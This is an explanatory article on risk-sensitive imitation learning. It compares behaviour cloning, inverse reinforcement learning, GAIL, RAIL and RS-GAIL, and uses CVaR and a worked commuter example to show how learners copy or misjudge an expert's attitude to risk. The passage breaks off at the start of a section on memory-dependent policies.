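# Risk-sensitive imitation learning from biased demonstrators

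## What does it mean to learn from an expert whose choices involve risk?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from examples of an expert's behaviour, such as recordings of a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define the learner's task as approximating the rule the expert uses to choose actions, given data about what the expert did. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easy to describe in words but hard to score with a formula. For example, a person can follow the instruction "drive as a careful person would", but an optimiser cannot use it. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give this difficulty as the motivation for the field, and list helicopter flight, driving,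 robot control and games among its successes.

Most such tasks have uncertain outcomes. A driver who stays well back from the car in front reveals something about where they are going, how fast they want to get there, and how much they mind a small chance of a crash. The driver may also misjudge that chance. The recorded actions reflect the driver's goal, attitude to risk and misjudgments together, and a program that simply copies the actions takes on all three. The field calls whoever supplies the examples an "expert", even if they are clumsy, badly informed or wrong about the odds.

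### States, actions, costs and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, which incurs a cost, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, whose total cost is the sum of the costs at each step, often discounted so that later costs count for less. Many authors write the same model with rewards to maximise, which are costs with the sign flipped.

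Because each step involves chance, the same policy can produce different total costs. Its return distribution is the set of possible totals and their probabilities. Its occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair. Multiplying each pair's cost by its frequency and summing the results gives the policy's average total cost.

For example, a commuter must choose between two roads. The safe road always costs 10, in a unit that combines time, fuel and damage. The fast road costs 5 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05, when there is a crash. There is one state with two actions, so a policy is the probability of taking each road. The average cost of the fast road is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.75.

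### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction. The designer collects pairs of states and expert actions, chooses a family of policies (typically a neural network) and adjusts the parameters to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define the loss as the average of −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in that state. The loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

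If the commuter takes the fast road on 90 mornings out of 100, the best-fitting policy takes it 90% of the time. The procedure doesn't measure how bad any outcome is, so the policy copies the commuter's view of crashes, whatever it was, along with the ten exceptions, without evaluating either. The method takes little computation, and according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) it needs neither a reward function nor knowledge of how the environment works. Its best-known weakness is compounding error, in which one small mistake takes the learner into a state the expert never showed, making another mistake more likely.

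Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to recover the expert's reasons. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from "how" the expert solves a task to "why" it behaves as it does. The learner starts with a guess at the expert's cost function and uses reinforcement learning, which is optimisation by trial and error, to find the best policy under that guess. If this policy beats the expert, the guess doesn't explain why the expert acted differently, so the learner assigns lower costs to the expert's choices and higher costs to the policy's, then tries again. The search ends when no policy does noticeably better than the expert. The learner then runs reinforcement learning once more on the recovered cost function to produce its final policy.

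Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state a common version of this in one line. Choose the cost function c that maximises

[the minimum over policies π of (average cost of π under c − H(π))] − average cost of the expert under c.

H(π) measures how random the policy is, so among policies of equal cost the procedure favours the most random one. The approach takes a lot of computation, since each new guess at the cost function can require another full run of reinforcement learning, but it gives the learner a cost function that it can apply to roads the expert never drove.

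Ho and Ermon asked why one should learn a cost function when the aim is a policy. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to searching for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. How closeness is measured depends on how the designer penalises unusual cost functions. With no penalty, the two measures match exactly. An exact match is not useful in practice because a finite set of demonstrations omits most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the learner would have to avoid all of them merely for lack of data.

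Their algorithm, GAIL, relaxes the requirement of an exact match. The learner first runs its current policy and records the trajectories. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Its output serves as a temporary cost, which is low for pairs that look like the expert's. The learner takes one reinforcement-learning step to reduce that cost, with a limit on how much the policy can change in that step. The cycle repeats, ideally until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

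Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with nearly every dataset size. It matched the expert on a simulated walking humanoid, while behaviour cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost function. None of them had the human tendency to misjudge danger, so the results show how well GAIL copies an expert but not whether the expert's behaviour was worth copying.

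### Turning an uncertain cost into one number

To compare a guaranteed 10 with a gamble between 5 and 60, a planner needs a risk measure, a function that turns an uncertain cost into a single number to minimise. The simplest risk measure is the average. An agent that minimises the average is risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral commuter takes the fast road because its average of 7.75 is less than 10. At the other extreme, a commuter who considers only the worst case takes the safe road, and would still take it if the chance of a crash were one in a billion.

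Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, find it unsatisfactory for a robot to consider only the average outcome or only the worst case. A car that does well on average may still crash more often than most passengers would accept, and a car that planned only for the worst case would never drive at all.

Two popular measures lie in between, and each takes a level α, the fraction of worst cases to consider. Value at risk (VaR) is the cost exceeded only in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.1, the VaR of the fast road is 5, because only 5% of trips cost more than that. VaR thus ranks the fast road ahead of the safe one, and would do so even if the crash cost 60 million. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar case with three outcomes, of probability 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One plan costs 1, 2 or 3 in these outcomes, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion. At α = 0.3,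 the VaR of the first plan is 2 and that of the second is 1.99, so an agent that minimises VaR picks the second plan despite its 0.2 probability of costing ten billion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst fraction α of cases. Take the worst tenth of all trips on the fast road. Crashes account for half of that tenth, because they make up 5% of trips. Uneventful trips costing 5 have to fill the other half. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore

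(0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 5) / 0.1 = 32.5.

The safe road always costs 10, so its CVaR is also 10. A commuter who minimises CVaR at this level takes the safe road, while the risk-neutral commuter, facing the same costs, takes the fast one.

People often define CVaR for continuous distributions as the average of all costs at or above the VaR, but that definition doesn't work here. Every trip on the fast road costs at least 5, so it would give 7.75, the plain average. Counting only costs strictly above the VaR would give 60. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that when many outcomes share the same cost, the average may have to include only some of them, as the sum above does with the uneventful trips. They write α for the share of cases outside the tail, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 here. The general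 definition goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) defines CVaR with an equivalent formula that avoids the splitting: the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of ν plus 1/α times the average amount by which the cost exceeds ν. For the fast road, the best threshold is 5. The average excess over 5 is 0.05 × 55 = 2.75, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5 + 2.75/0.1 = 32.5, as before. For any α of at least 0.05, the fast road's CVaR is 5 + 2.75/α, which equals the safe road's 10 at α = 0.55. Someone who minimises CVaR therefore prefers the safe road if their α is below 0.55 and the fast road if it is above. At α = 1, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the average cost.

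Sarykalin and colleagues point out that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, because VaR ignores the extreme tail, where data are scarce, and that CVaR can do worse when the model of the tail is poor. For example, a learner that observes 20 of the commuter's trips on the fast road has a 36% chance of seeing no crash. In that case, if it relied on those trips alone, it would estimate the road's CVaR at 5.

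### What goes wrong when the learner assumes a risk-neutral expert

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that an expert judges choices by their average outcome. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) describe this as the field's prevailing assumption and reject it, citing decades of experiments in which people departed from it. In their own study, ten people drove in a simulator behind an erratic leading car, and their styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral.

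A learner that assumes the expert is risk-neutral can mistake risk aversion for a higher cost, and then mispredict what the expert will do when the risks change. Suppose the commuter minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 and so takes the safe road every morning. A risk-neutral learner that knows the odds and the other costs can explain this only by inferring that a crash costs more than 105, the value at which the two roads have the same average cost. Say it settles on 110, which fits every observation so far. The council then improves the fast road, and the chance of a crash falls to 1%. With a crash at 110, the learner computes an average cost of about 6 for the fast road and predicts that the commuter will switch. But the commuter's CVaR for the improved road, with a crash at its true cost of 60, is (0.01 × 60 + 0.09 × 5) / 0.1 = 10.5, so the commuter stays on the safe road.

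### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a family of risk measures that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) introduced for finance. The paper sets out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have and calls measures with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone apply the idea to robots by imagining an agency that makes each robot's owner put down a deposit against the costs the robot may incur. The risk measure sets the size of the deposit.

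Monotonicity means that if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit must be at least as large. Translation invariance means that adding a fixed charge of 3 raises the deposit by exactly 3. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so a change of currency cannot alter a decision. Subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots together is never more than the sum of their separate deposits, because low costs from one can offset high costs from the other.

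These properties rule out some common practice. Engineers often minimise the average cost plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone describe two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the four disturbances, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's costs are more spread out, so its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. A robot minimising this sum would choose the second controller, even though its cost is higher in one case and no lower in the others, which violates monotonicity.

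VaR is not subadditive. If three cars take the fast road independently, each has a VaR of 5 at α = 0.1, so their separate deposits total 15. The chance that at least one crashes is about 14%, which is above α, so the VaR of their combined cost is 70, even though nothing about any car has changed. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

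Coherence has an equivalent description that matters more for learning from people. Every coherent risk measure equals the highest average cost of a plan over some set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. A risk-neutral agent's envelope contains only the true distribution. For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains every distribution that multiplies the true probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.1 the multiplier can reach 10, so the worst distribution raises the chance of a crash from 0.05 to 0.5. The average cost is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5, the same figure as before. A well-informed commuter who minimises CVaR at this level makes the same choice between these roads as a risk-neutral commuter who believes that half of all trips on the fast road end in a crash.

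Singh and colleagues value this description because it also covers doubt about the probabilities themselves, which economists call ambiguity. They illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose to draw from the known urn whether they are offered $10 for red or $10 for black. No single belief about the unknown urn would justify both choices for someone who goes by expected payoff, but a person who judges each bet by the worst mixture they consider possible will choose the known urn both times.

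The axioms are proposals about how an agent should assess risk, and applying them to human experts requires the further assumption that experts do assess it that way. The plain average and the worst case both satisfy all four axioms, so a designer cannot use coherence to choose α. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity means much in low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot's posture and gaze direction contribute separate costs, but the robot cannot incur them independently.

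### Other things that researchers call "risk"

So far, risk has meant variation in outcomes. The expert's costs are known and fixed, but which one occurs is random. A risk measure such as CVaR reflects the size of the costs as well as their spread, while what Sarykalin and colleagues call a deviation measure reflects only the spread. Adding 20 to every cost on the fast road would raise its CVaR by 20 but leave its spread unchanged.

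Risk can also mean uncertainty about what the expert wants. A commuter who always takes the safe road may fear crashes or may like the view. A learner that cannot tell which explanation is correct risks pursuing the wrong goal, even when the outcome of every action is certain. CVaR can also be taken over candidate cost functions instead of over trips, but the resulting caution protects against the learner's uncertainty about the goal and does not reflect the expert's attitude to crashes.

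In robotics, "risk" is often a learned estimate of hazard. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot calls for human help in states that are unfamiliar or "risky". A state is risky if the robot's estimated probability of completing the task from it is low. This estimate involves no preference between gambles, so two people with opposite attitudes to danger could agree on it.

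Statisticians use "risk" to mean expected prediction error, so "empirical risk minimisation", the standard name for fitting a model to data, does not imply caution. This sense is the most likely to mislead because the imitation literature also uses it. When Rajaraman and colleagues bound the "0-1 risk" of a cloned policy, they mean the probability that it picks a different action from the expert's. Ho and Ermon's appendix likewise refers to the "expected risk" of a classifier. A copy that disagrees with the commuter on one morning in twenty has a risk of 0.05 in this sense, whether it wrongly takes the safe road or the fast one.

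### Slips, misjudgements and preferences

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that imperfect experts may introduce "bias or errors" into the data. When risk is involved, it helps to distinguish bias from error, and both from a preference.

Noise is random error in the expert's actions. A commuter who means to take the fast road but misses the turning one morning in ten produces noisy data. With enough mornings on record, a learner that follows the most common choice will recover the commuter's intention.

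Systematic bias is an error of judgement in the same direction each time. Suppose a risk-neutral commuter believes that the chance of a crash is 15% when it is really 5%. They estimate the fast road's average cost at 13.25, so they take the safe road every day. Observing them for a thousand more mornings would only show the same mistake repeated. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, describes regular distortions of this kind.

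A genuine dislike of risk is not an error. A commuter who knows that the chance is 5% and minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 also has good reason to take the safe road every day, and the record of their trips is identical to the biased commuter's. But the biased commuter loses 2.25 on an average morning by their own standard, so a good assistant would send them down the fast road and leave the risk-averse commuter on the safe one.

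Bias can also make an expert take more risk than they intend. Suppose a commuter minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 but believes that crashes happen on one trip in 200, a tenth of the true rate. They calculate the fast road's CVaR as (0.005 × 60 + 0.095 × 5) / 0.1 = 7.75, and they take it. They look to an observer like a well-informed, risk-neutral driver, but they are a cautious person running a risk they would refuse if they knew the odds. A faithful copy of their driving would run that risk on their behalf every day.

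### Watching, practising and asking

A learner's options here depend on what it has access to besides the recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, the learner has only a fixed set of trajectories. In the second, it also knows exactly how the environment responds to actions. In the third, it can consult the expert as it goes.

In passive learning, the learner works from a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot query the expert further. Basic behaviour cloning needs only these demonstrations. IRL and GAIL don't query the expert either, but they usually require environment interaction, in which the learner runs its own policy in a simulator or in the world and observes the results. GAIL does this in every iteration. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL uses demonstrations efficiently but environment interaction much less so. It needed about as many environment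 steps as it had taken to train the experts from scratch on the true costs.

In active querying, the learner chooses which further demonstrations, answers or corrections to request. The standard example is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which the learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in the situations that came up, and the learner adds those answers to its data and retrains. Ho and Ermon note that their own method, GAIL, has to explore at random to discover which actions bring it closer to the expert, whereas DAgger can query the expert.

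A learner can find out different things about the commuter depending on its access. A passive learner sees only which road the commuter took. A learner that practises on the fast road in an accurate simulator can correct its own estimate of the odds by finding that 5% of trips end in a crash, but practice won't reveal what the commuter believes about those odds or how much they mind them. The learner could find out by telling the commuter that the road has improved and the chance of a crash is now 1%, then asking which way they would go. If they accept the figure, the risk-neutral commuter who had overestimated the danger will switch to the fast road, and the one who minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 will stay on their current road.

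## How can a learner match an expert's worst outcomes as well as its average?

Matching the expert's occupancy measure, as GAIL does, keeps a learner's average cost close to the expert's but does less to control the learner's worst trajectories. Ten mistakes spread over ten trips produce the same occupancy measure as ten mistakes in just one of those trips, but the trip with all ten is far more likely to end in disaster.

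### GAIL's costly trajectories

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) looked for this problem in five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Humanoid, the goal is to move a simulated body with one or two legs forward quickly. The experts were the policies that Ho and Ermon had trained for their GAIL experiments. Santara and colleagues trained GAIL on between 18 and 240 expert trajectories, depending on the task. They measured the cost of new trajectories under the task's true cost function, which the learner had never seen.

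On Hopper and Humanoid, they plotted the costs of 250 trajectories and found that GAIL's costs had a heavier tail than the expert's, meaning very costly trajectories were more common. They also estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 (0.9 in their notation) on all five tasks, for GAIL and for their own method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL).

| Task | Expert's CVaR (α = 0.1) | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
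| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

Most of these costs are negative because the tasks reward forward progress. Lower is better throughout, so −3,728 beats −1,348.

GAIL had a worse CVaR than the expert on four of the five tasks. The exception was Walker, where the expert had a VaR of −5,403 but a CVaR of only −2,311, so a few of its trajectories went very badly.

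These figures are weak evidence for a claim about rare events. Each comes from 50 trajectories, so a CVaR at α = 0.1 averages the costs of only about five, and Santara and colleagues give no error bars. They report average costs only as learning curves, which makes it hard to tell whether GAIL had a problem specific to the tail or had learned the tasks less well overall.

### RAIL adds a penalty for the tail

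GAIL's discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The learner looks for the policy π that minimises the following sum, while the discriminator is adjusted to maximise it:

average of log D over the learner's pairs + average of log(1 − D) over the expert's pairs − H(π).

RAIL adds one more term to the sum:

λ × CVaR of the learner's trajectory costs.

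The weight λ sets how much the tail matters. A trajectory's cost is the discounted sum, over its steps, of a quantity that rises with D. Training does not use the true cost function, so the "worst" trajectories during training are those that look least like the expert's. Ideally, these are also the ones that go badly.

RAIL computes the CVaR with the formula from the previous section and learns the formula's threshold ν as another parameter. In each iteration, the learner generates trajectories, estimates their CVaR, and then adjusts the discriminator, the policy and ν in turn. Santara and colleagues used a coarse search to choose λ for each task, and the chosen values ranged from 0.25 to 0.75.

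RAIL had a better CVaR than GAIL on every task. As a share of the expert's CVaR, the improvement ranged from 22 percentage points on HalfCheetah to 89 on Hopper. RAIL also beat the expert on Hopper and Walker, and very narrowly on Humanoid. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2018), a two-page conference version, adds that the method achieves this without degrading GAIL's average performance, and supports the claim with learning curves.

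### Holding the learner to the expert's CVaR

RAIL pushes tail risk down however much risk the expert took. Lacotte and colleagues set a different goal for their method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL). The learner should have the lowest average cost it can, provided its CVaR is no worse than the expert's:

minimise the average cost of π, subject to CVaR(π) ≤ CVaR(expert).

The commuter who minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 drives the safe road, whose CVaR of 10 becomes the learner's limit. The fast road would lower the learner's average cost to 7.75, but its CVaR of 32.5 exceeds that limit. A risk-neutral commuter drives the fast road, which raises the limit to 32.5. The fast road is then allowed and has the lowest average cost, so the same rule reproduces both commuters' choices.

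Optimisers often handle a constraint by putting a price on breaking it. This gives the Lagrangian form of the problem, in which the learner chooses π to minimise the largest value, over all prices λ ≥ 0, of

[average cost of π − average cost of the expert] + λ × [CVaR(π) − CVaR(expert)].

If the learner's CVaR is higher than the expert's, a large enough λ makes the sum arbitrarily large, so no such policy can be the solution. Compared with the cautious commuter, a learner on the fast road saves 2.25 on average but has a CVaR 22.5 higher. The sum is −2.25 + 22.5λ, so the fast road is a bad choice for any λ above 0.1.

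The learner can't solve this problem directly because the expert's costs are unknown. Lacotte and colleagues therefore train it against an adversary that picks the cost function. For each policy, the adversary searches for the costs under which the learner compares worst with the expert on the average and the tail combined. A policy that does well against every cost function also does well against the true one. As in GAIL, the adversary is a discriminator network, and the full objective includes the entropy bonus H(π) and a penalty on unusual cost functions.

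Lacotte and colleagues also reorder the problem, choosing λ before training. They try a limited number of values by grid search, and their reported experiments use λ = 0.5 on two tasks and 0.05 on the other two. Fixing λ means the limit on CVaR is no longer strict, since a learner can exceed it if it lowers its average cost enough. At λ = 0.05, a learner that knew the commuter's true costs would take the fast road despite the expert's caution, because −2.25 + 22.5 × 0.05 is below zero.

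### Comparing two sets of occupancy measures

GAIL compares the learner's occupancy measure with the expert's, and Lacotte and colleagues proved that RS-GAIL compares a set of such measures for each. The sets arise because the risk envelope lets CVaR be written as an average cost under distorted probabilities. Here the outcomes are entire trajectories, and making some more likely and others less likely changes how often each state-action pair occurs, which gives a distorted occupancy measure. Each permitted distortion gives one such measure, and together these measures describe the policy's risk.

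With RS-GAIL's combination of average and CVaR, a distortion can multiply a trajectory's probability by anything from 1/(1 + λ) to (1 + λ/α)/(1 + λ). At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, these limits are 2/3 and 4. An expert on the fast road crashes on 5% of trips, so its set contains crash rates from about 3.3% to 20%. At 20%, the average cost is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 16, which equals the weighted average of the road's mean cost and its CVaR, (7.75 + 0.5 × 32.5)/1.5.

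RS-GAIL finds the distance from each distorted measure in the learner's set to the closest one in the expert's set, and uses the largest distance as the loss. A perfect copy has the same set as the expert, so its loss is zero. If a learner on the same road crashes on 10% of trips, its plain crash rate is only 5 percentage points above the expert's, but its set reaches up to 40%, which is 20 points beyond anything in the expert's set. A learner that never crashes also differs from the expert by 5 points, but it is only 3.3 points from the nearest measure in the expert's set. In this example, the method penalises extra danger much more heavily than extra safety.

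When λ is zero, each set shrinks to the single undistorted occupancy measure, and RS-GAIL becomes ordinary GAIL.

Lacotte and colleagues developed two versions that measure the distance between distributions differently. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as GAIL does, which reflects how well the best possible discriminator could tell two distributions apart. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

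### The training loop

The designer supplies expert trajectories and chooses α and λ. Lacotte and colleagues start the Jensen–Shannon version with 100 iterations of ordinary GAIL, because risk-sensitive training from scratch tends to get stuck at poor solutions. Each later iteration has four steps.

1. The learner runs its current policy and records a batch of trajectories, 100 in the experiments.
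2. The discriminator assigns a cost to every trajectory, the learner's and the expert's alike. The program estimates the VaR of each group, which marks where its worst fraction α begins.
3. The program adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between learner and expert in average cost plus λ times CVaR. Ordinary trajectories have a weight of 1 in this update, and those in the tail have a weight of 1 + λ/α.
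4. The program adjusts the policy to lower the learner's average cost plus λ times its CVaR under the new discriminator, with a limit on how far the policy can move. For the CVaR part, only trajectories above the VaR count, and they count in proportion to how far above it they are.

With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the third step gives a trajectory in the tail about 2.7 times the weight of an ordinary one. Lowering λ to 0.05 reduces this ratio to 1.17, so the discriminator's update is close to GAIL's.

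### Why a close match can still have a bad tail

Lacotte and colleagues proved that bringing GAIL's occupancy measure close to the expert's guarantees much less for CVaR than for average cost. They consider cost functions that assign similar costs to similar state-action pairs. If the Wasserstein distance between two policies' occupancy measures is at most δ, their average costs differ by at most δ under any such function. Under the same bound, however, the largest possible gap in CVaR across all environments, policies and such cost functions is at least δ/α.

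At α = 0.1, a distance of 0.2 can therefore go with a CVaR gap of 2, ten times as large, because the entire difference can fall in the worst tenth of trips. Suppose the expert and the learner both have a cost of 5 on nine trips in ten, and on the tenth the expert's cost is 10 and the learner's is 12. Their average costs over all trips are 5.5 and 5.7, a difference of 0.2, but their average costs over the worst tenth differ by 2. At α = 0.01, the same difference in overall averages could go with a CVaR gap of 20.

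The theorem describes a worst case, so a particular learner may do far better. It also gives no upper limit on the gap. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives one for learners that match the expert's return distribution instead of its occupancy measure. If the learner's and expert's return distributions are within a Wasserstein distance ε, their CVaRs differ by at most ε/α at every level α. In the example above, the return distributions are 0.2 apart, and the CVaR gap at α = 0.1 is 2, the largest this bound allows.

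### Testing risk-sensitive GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues compared GAIL, RAIL and RS-GAIL on four control tasks. The standard versions of the tasks are deterministic, so the researchers added noise. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. For one of the two directions, they multiplied the force by a random whole number from 0 to 8 one time in five. In Pendulum, the agent applies a twisting force to a pendulum, and they increased that force by a random amount one time in five. The experts on these two tasks were policies trained to reduce CVaR.

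Lacotte and colleagues added noise to the costs in the Hopper and Walker tasks. They first trained an expert without noise and grouped the state-action pairs it visited into clusters. They then multiplied costs by a random factor that tended to be larger in clusters the expert rarely visited. The expert had never encountered this noise, so its apparent caution comes from where they placed it. These two tasks therefore test whether a learner stays in the clusters the expert often visits, and they give less evidence about whether it can copy a deliberate attitude to risk.

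Lacotte and colleagues gave every method 100 expert trajectories, more than Ho and Ermon used on most tasks, because only trajectories that fall in the tail help to estimate it. After training, they ran each method for 100 more iterations and tested each of the resulting 100 policies on 300 trajectories. They repeated the whole process with ten random seeds. The table gives the average CVaR at α = 0.3, with 95% confidence intervals, for the Jensen–Shannon version of RS-GAIL and the methods compared with it.

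| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

The clearest result is on CartPole, where GAIL's average cost was −296, fairly close to the expert's −333, but its CVaR was little more than a third of the expert's. RS-GAIL closed about half of the CVaR gap, and its interval doesn't overlap with those of GAIL and RAIL, which just touch each other.

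RS-GAIL also had the best CVaR on the other three tasks, but its interval overlaps with RAIL's on all three and with GAIL's on Pendulum and Hopper. No method came near the expert on Pendulum, where a random policy has a CVaR of 1,812. Lacotte and colleagues think more training and tuning would close the gap. On Hopper, RAIL scored −5,895 against RS-GAIL's −5,882 on average cost plus λ times CVaR, the quantity RS-GAIL is designed to minimise. That difference is tiny compared with the intervals, which extend more than 200 on either side.

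They also report results for the best 10 of the last 100 policies, and say that RS-GAIL's advantage is statistically significant among these. On Walker, RS-GAIL matches the expert, and its interval doesn't overlap with RAIL's (−6,451 ± 129 against −6,172 ± 136). On Hopper the two intervals still overlap. These figures are also less useful to anyone deploying the method, because picking the best policies requires the true costs, which an imitation learner doesn't have.

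The Wasserstein version did worse, with a CVaR on CartPole of −59 ± 27, compared with −30 ± 14 for a Wasserstein form of GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that their networks were too small, since this version also requires their weights to stay within narrow limits.

### The dispute over RAIL

Lacotte and colleagues object that RAIL leaves the expert's risk out of the comparison. RAIL distorts the learner's occupancy measure to emphasise bad trajectories, then compares the result with the expert's undistorted measure. If an expert crashes on 5% of trips and a learner copies it perfectly, then with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the learner's distorted crash rate rises to 20%, which RAIL compares with the expert's undistorted 5%. RAIL therefore penalises the learner for being exactly as risky as the expert, and a learner that crashed on 2% of trips would do better.

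Santara and colleagues intended something close to this. They say they want to minimise tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences", and their learner achieved a better CVaR than the expert on three tasks. This is desirable if the expert's bad trajectories are accidents, but if the expert knowingly accepts some danger to save time, RAIL replaces that choice with the designer's settings for α and λ.

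The two groups also disagree about the finding that motivated RAIL. Lacotte and colleagues used what appears to be the same GAIL code but did not see such poor tails. They found this unsurprising because the original tasks are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policies. Neither paper settles why the results differ. Each of the original figures is based on only 50 trajectories, and an unlucky training run could account for some of the gap. Still, on Lacotte and colleagues' own noisy CartPole, GAIL had a good average but a clearly worse tail than the expert. Both groups' results therefore support the general concern, though the size of the original effect is in doubt.

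Another objection concerns the gradient RAIL uses to train its discriminator, which depends on how a trajectory's total cost changes when the cost function changes. The paper's derivation gives this change as a single number that depends only on the discount factor and the trajectory's length. It should also depend on which states and actions the trajectory contains, since changing the cost of a crash doesn't change the total cost of a trip without one. Lacotte and colleagues say the published gradient "does not seem to be correct" and used a corrected version in their experiments. They don't say how much the error affected RAIL's original results.

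### What both methods leave open

RAIL and RS-GAIL each use CVaR at a single level, which Lazzati and Metelli criticise for capturing only a small part of the expert's attitude to risk. Suppose a third road costs 32.5 on one trip in ten, because of a long delay, and 5 otherwise. Its average cost is 7.75 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 32.5, both the same as the fast road's, so a learner judged only on those two measures would have no reason to prefer either road. But nobody crashes on the third road, and at α = 0.05 its CVaR is still 32.5 while the fast road's is 60. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that both methods produce policies without memory, which in general can't reproduce an expert's handling of risk.

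Both methods must interact with the environment many times. On CartPole, RS-GAIL used 100 trajectories in each of 300 iterations before the final test period, or 30,000 attempts at the task. During many of those attempts, the policy is still bad at avoiding disasters. Santara and colleagues acknowledge that RAIL has to act in the real world while it learns, and suggest a simulator as one way to avoid this.

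A later method, from Wu, Zhao and Wu's *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learns from fixed demonstrations without any interaction. It treats the cost of each state-action pair as random and looks for cost distributions under which the expert is no more likely than the learner to exceed any cost threshold. It then trains the policy to reduce CVaR at α = 0.05. Wu and colleagues tested the method on versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker with occasional large penalties, using ten trajectories from an expert trained to reduce CVaR. On HalfCheetah it scored −3,469, close to the expert's −3,540, while behaviour cloning scored −2,828. These are overall scores, not CVaRs, so they are weaker evidence about the tail. The designer must also still choose the risk measure. Wu and colleagues report that the exact choice matters little if it is not too far from the expert's real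 preference, so the designer needs a rough idea of that preference beforehand.

Neither RAIL nor RS-GAIL queries the expert, and neither detects when the expert has misjudged a risk. For example, the cautious commuter from earlier drives the fast road because they believe crashes are ten times rarer than they are. That choice has a true CVaR of 32.5, which RS-GAIL uses as the learner's limit. RAIL would push the learner towards fewer crashes, which is what the commuter would want in this case, but it would push just as hard if the commuter had known the odds and chosen the fast road anyway.

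## Why does copying an expert's handling of risk require memory?

RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL both learn memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current state without regard to the costs the agent has already incurred. This does not hurt an agent that minimises its average cost, because past costs are the same whichever action it takes next. An agent that is sensitive to the tail of its total cost may need to track past costs, because a loss that is otherwise harmless can be ruinous when earlier costs were high.

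### A two-step example

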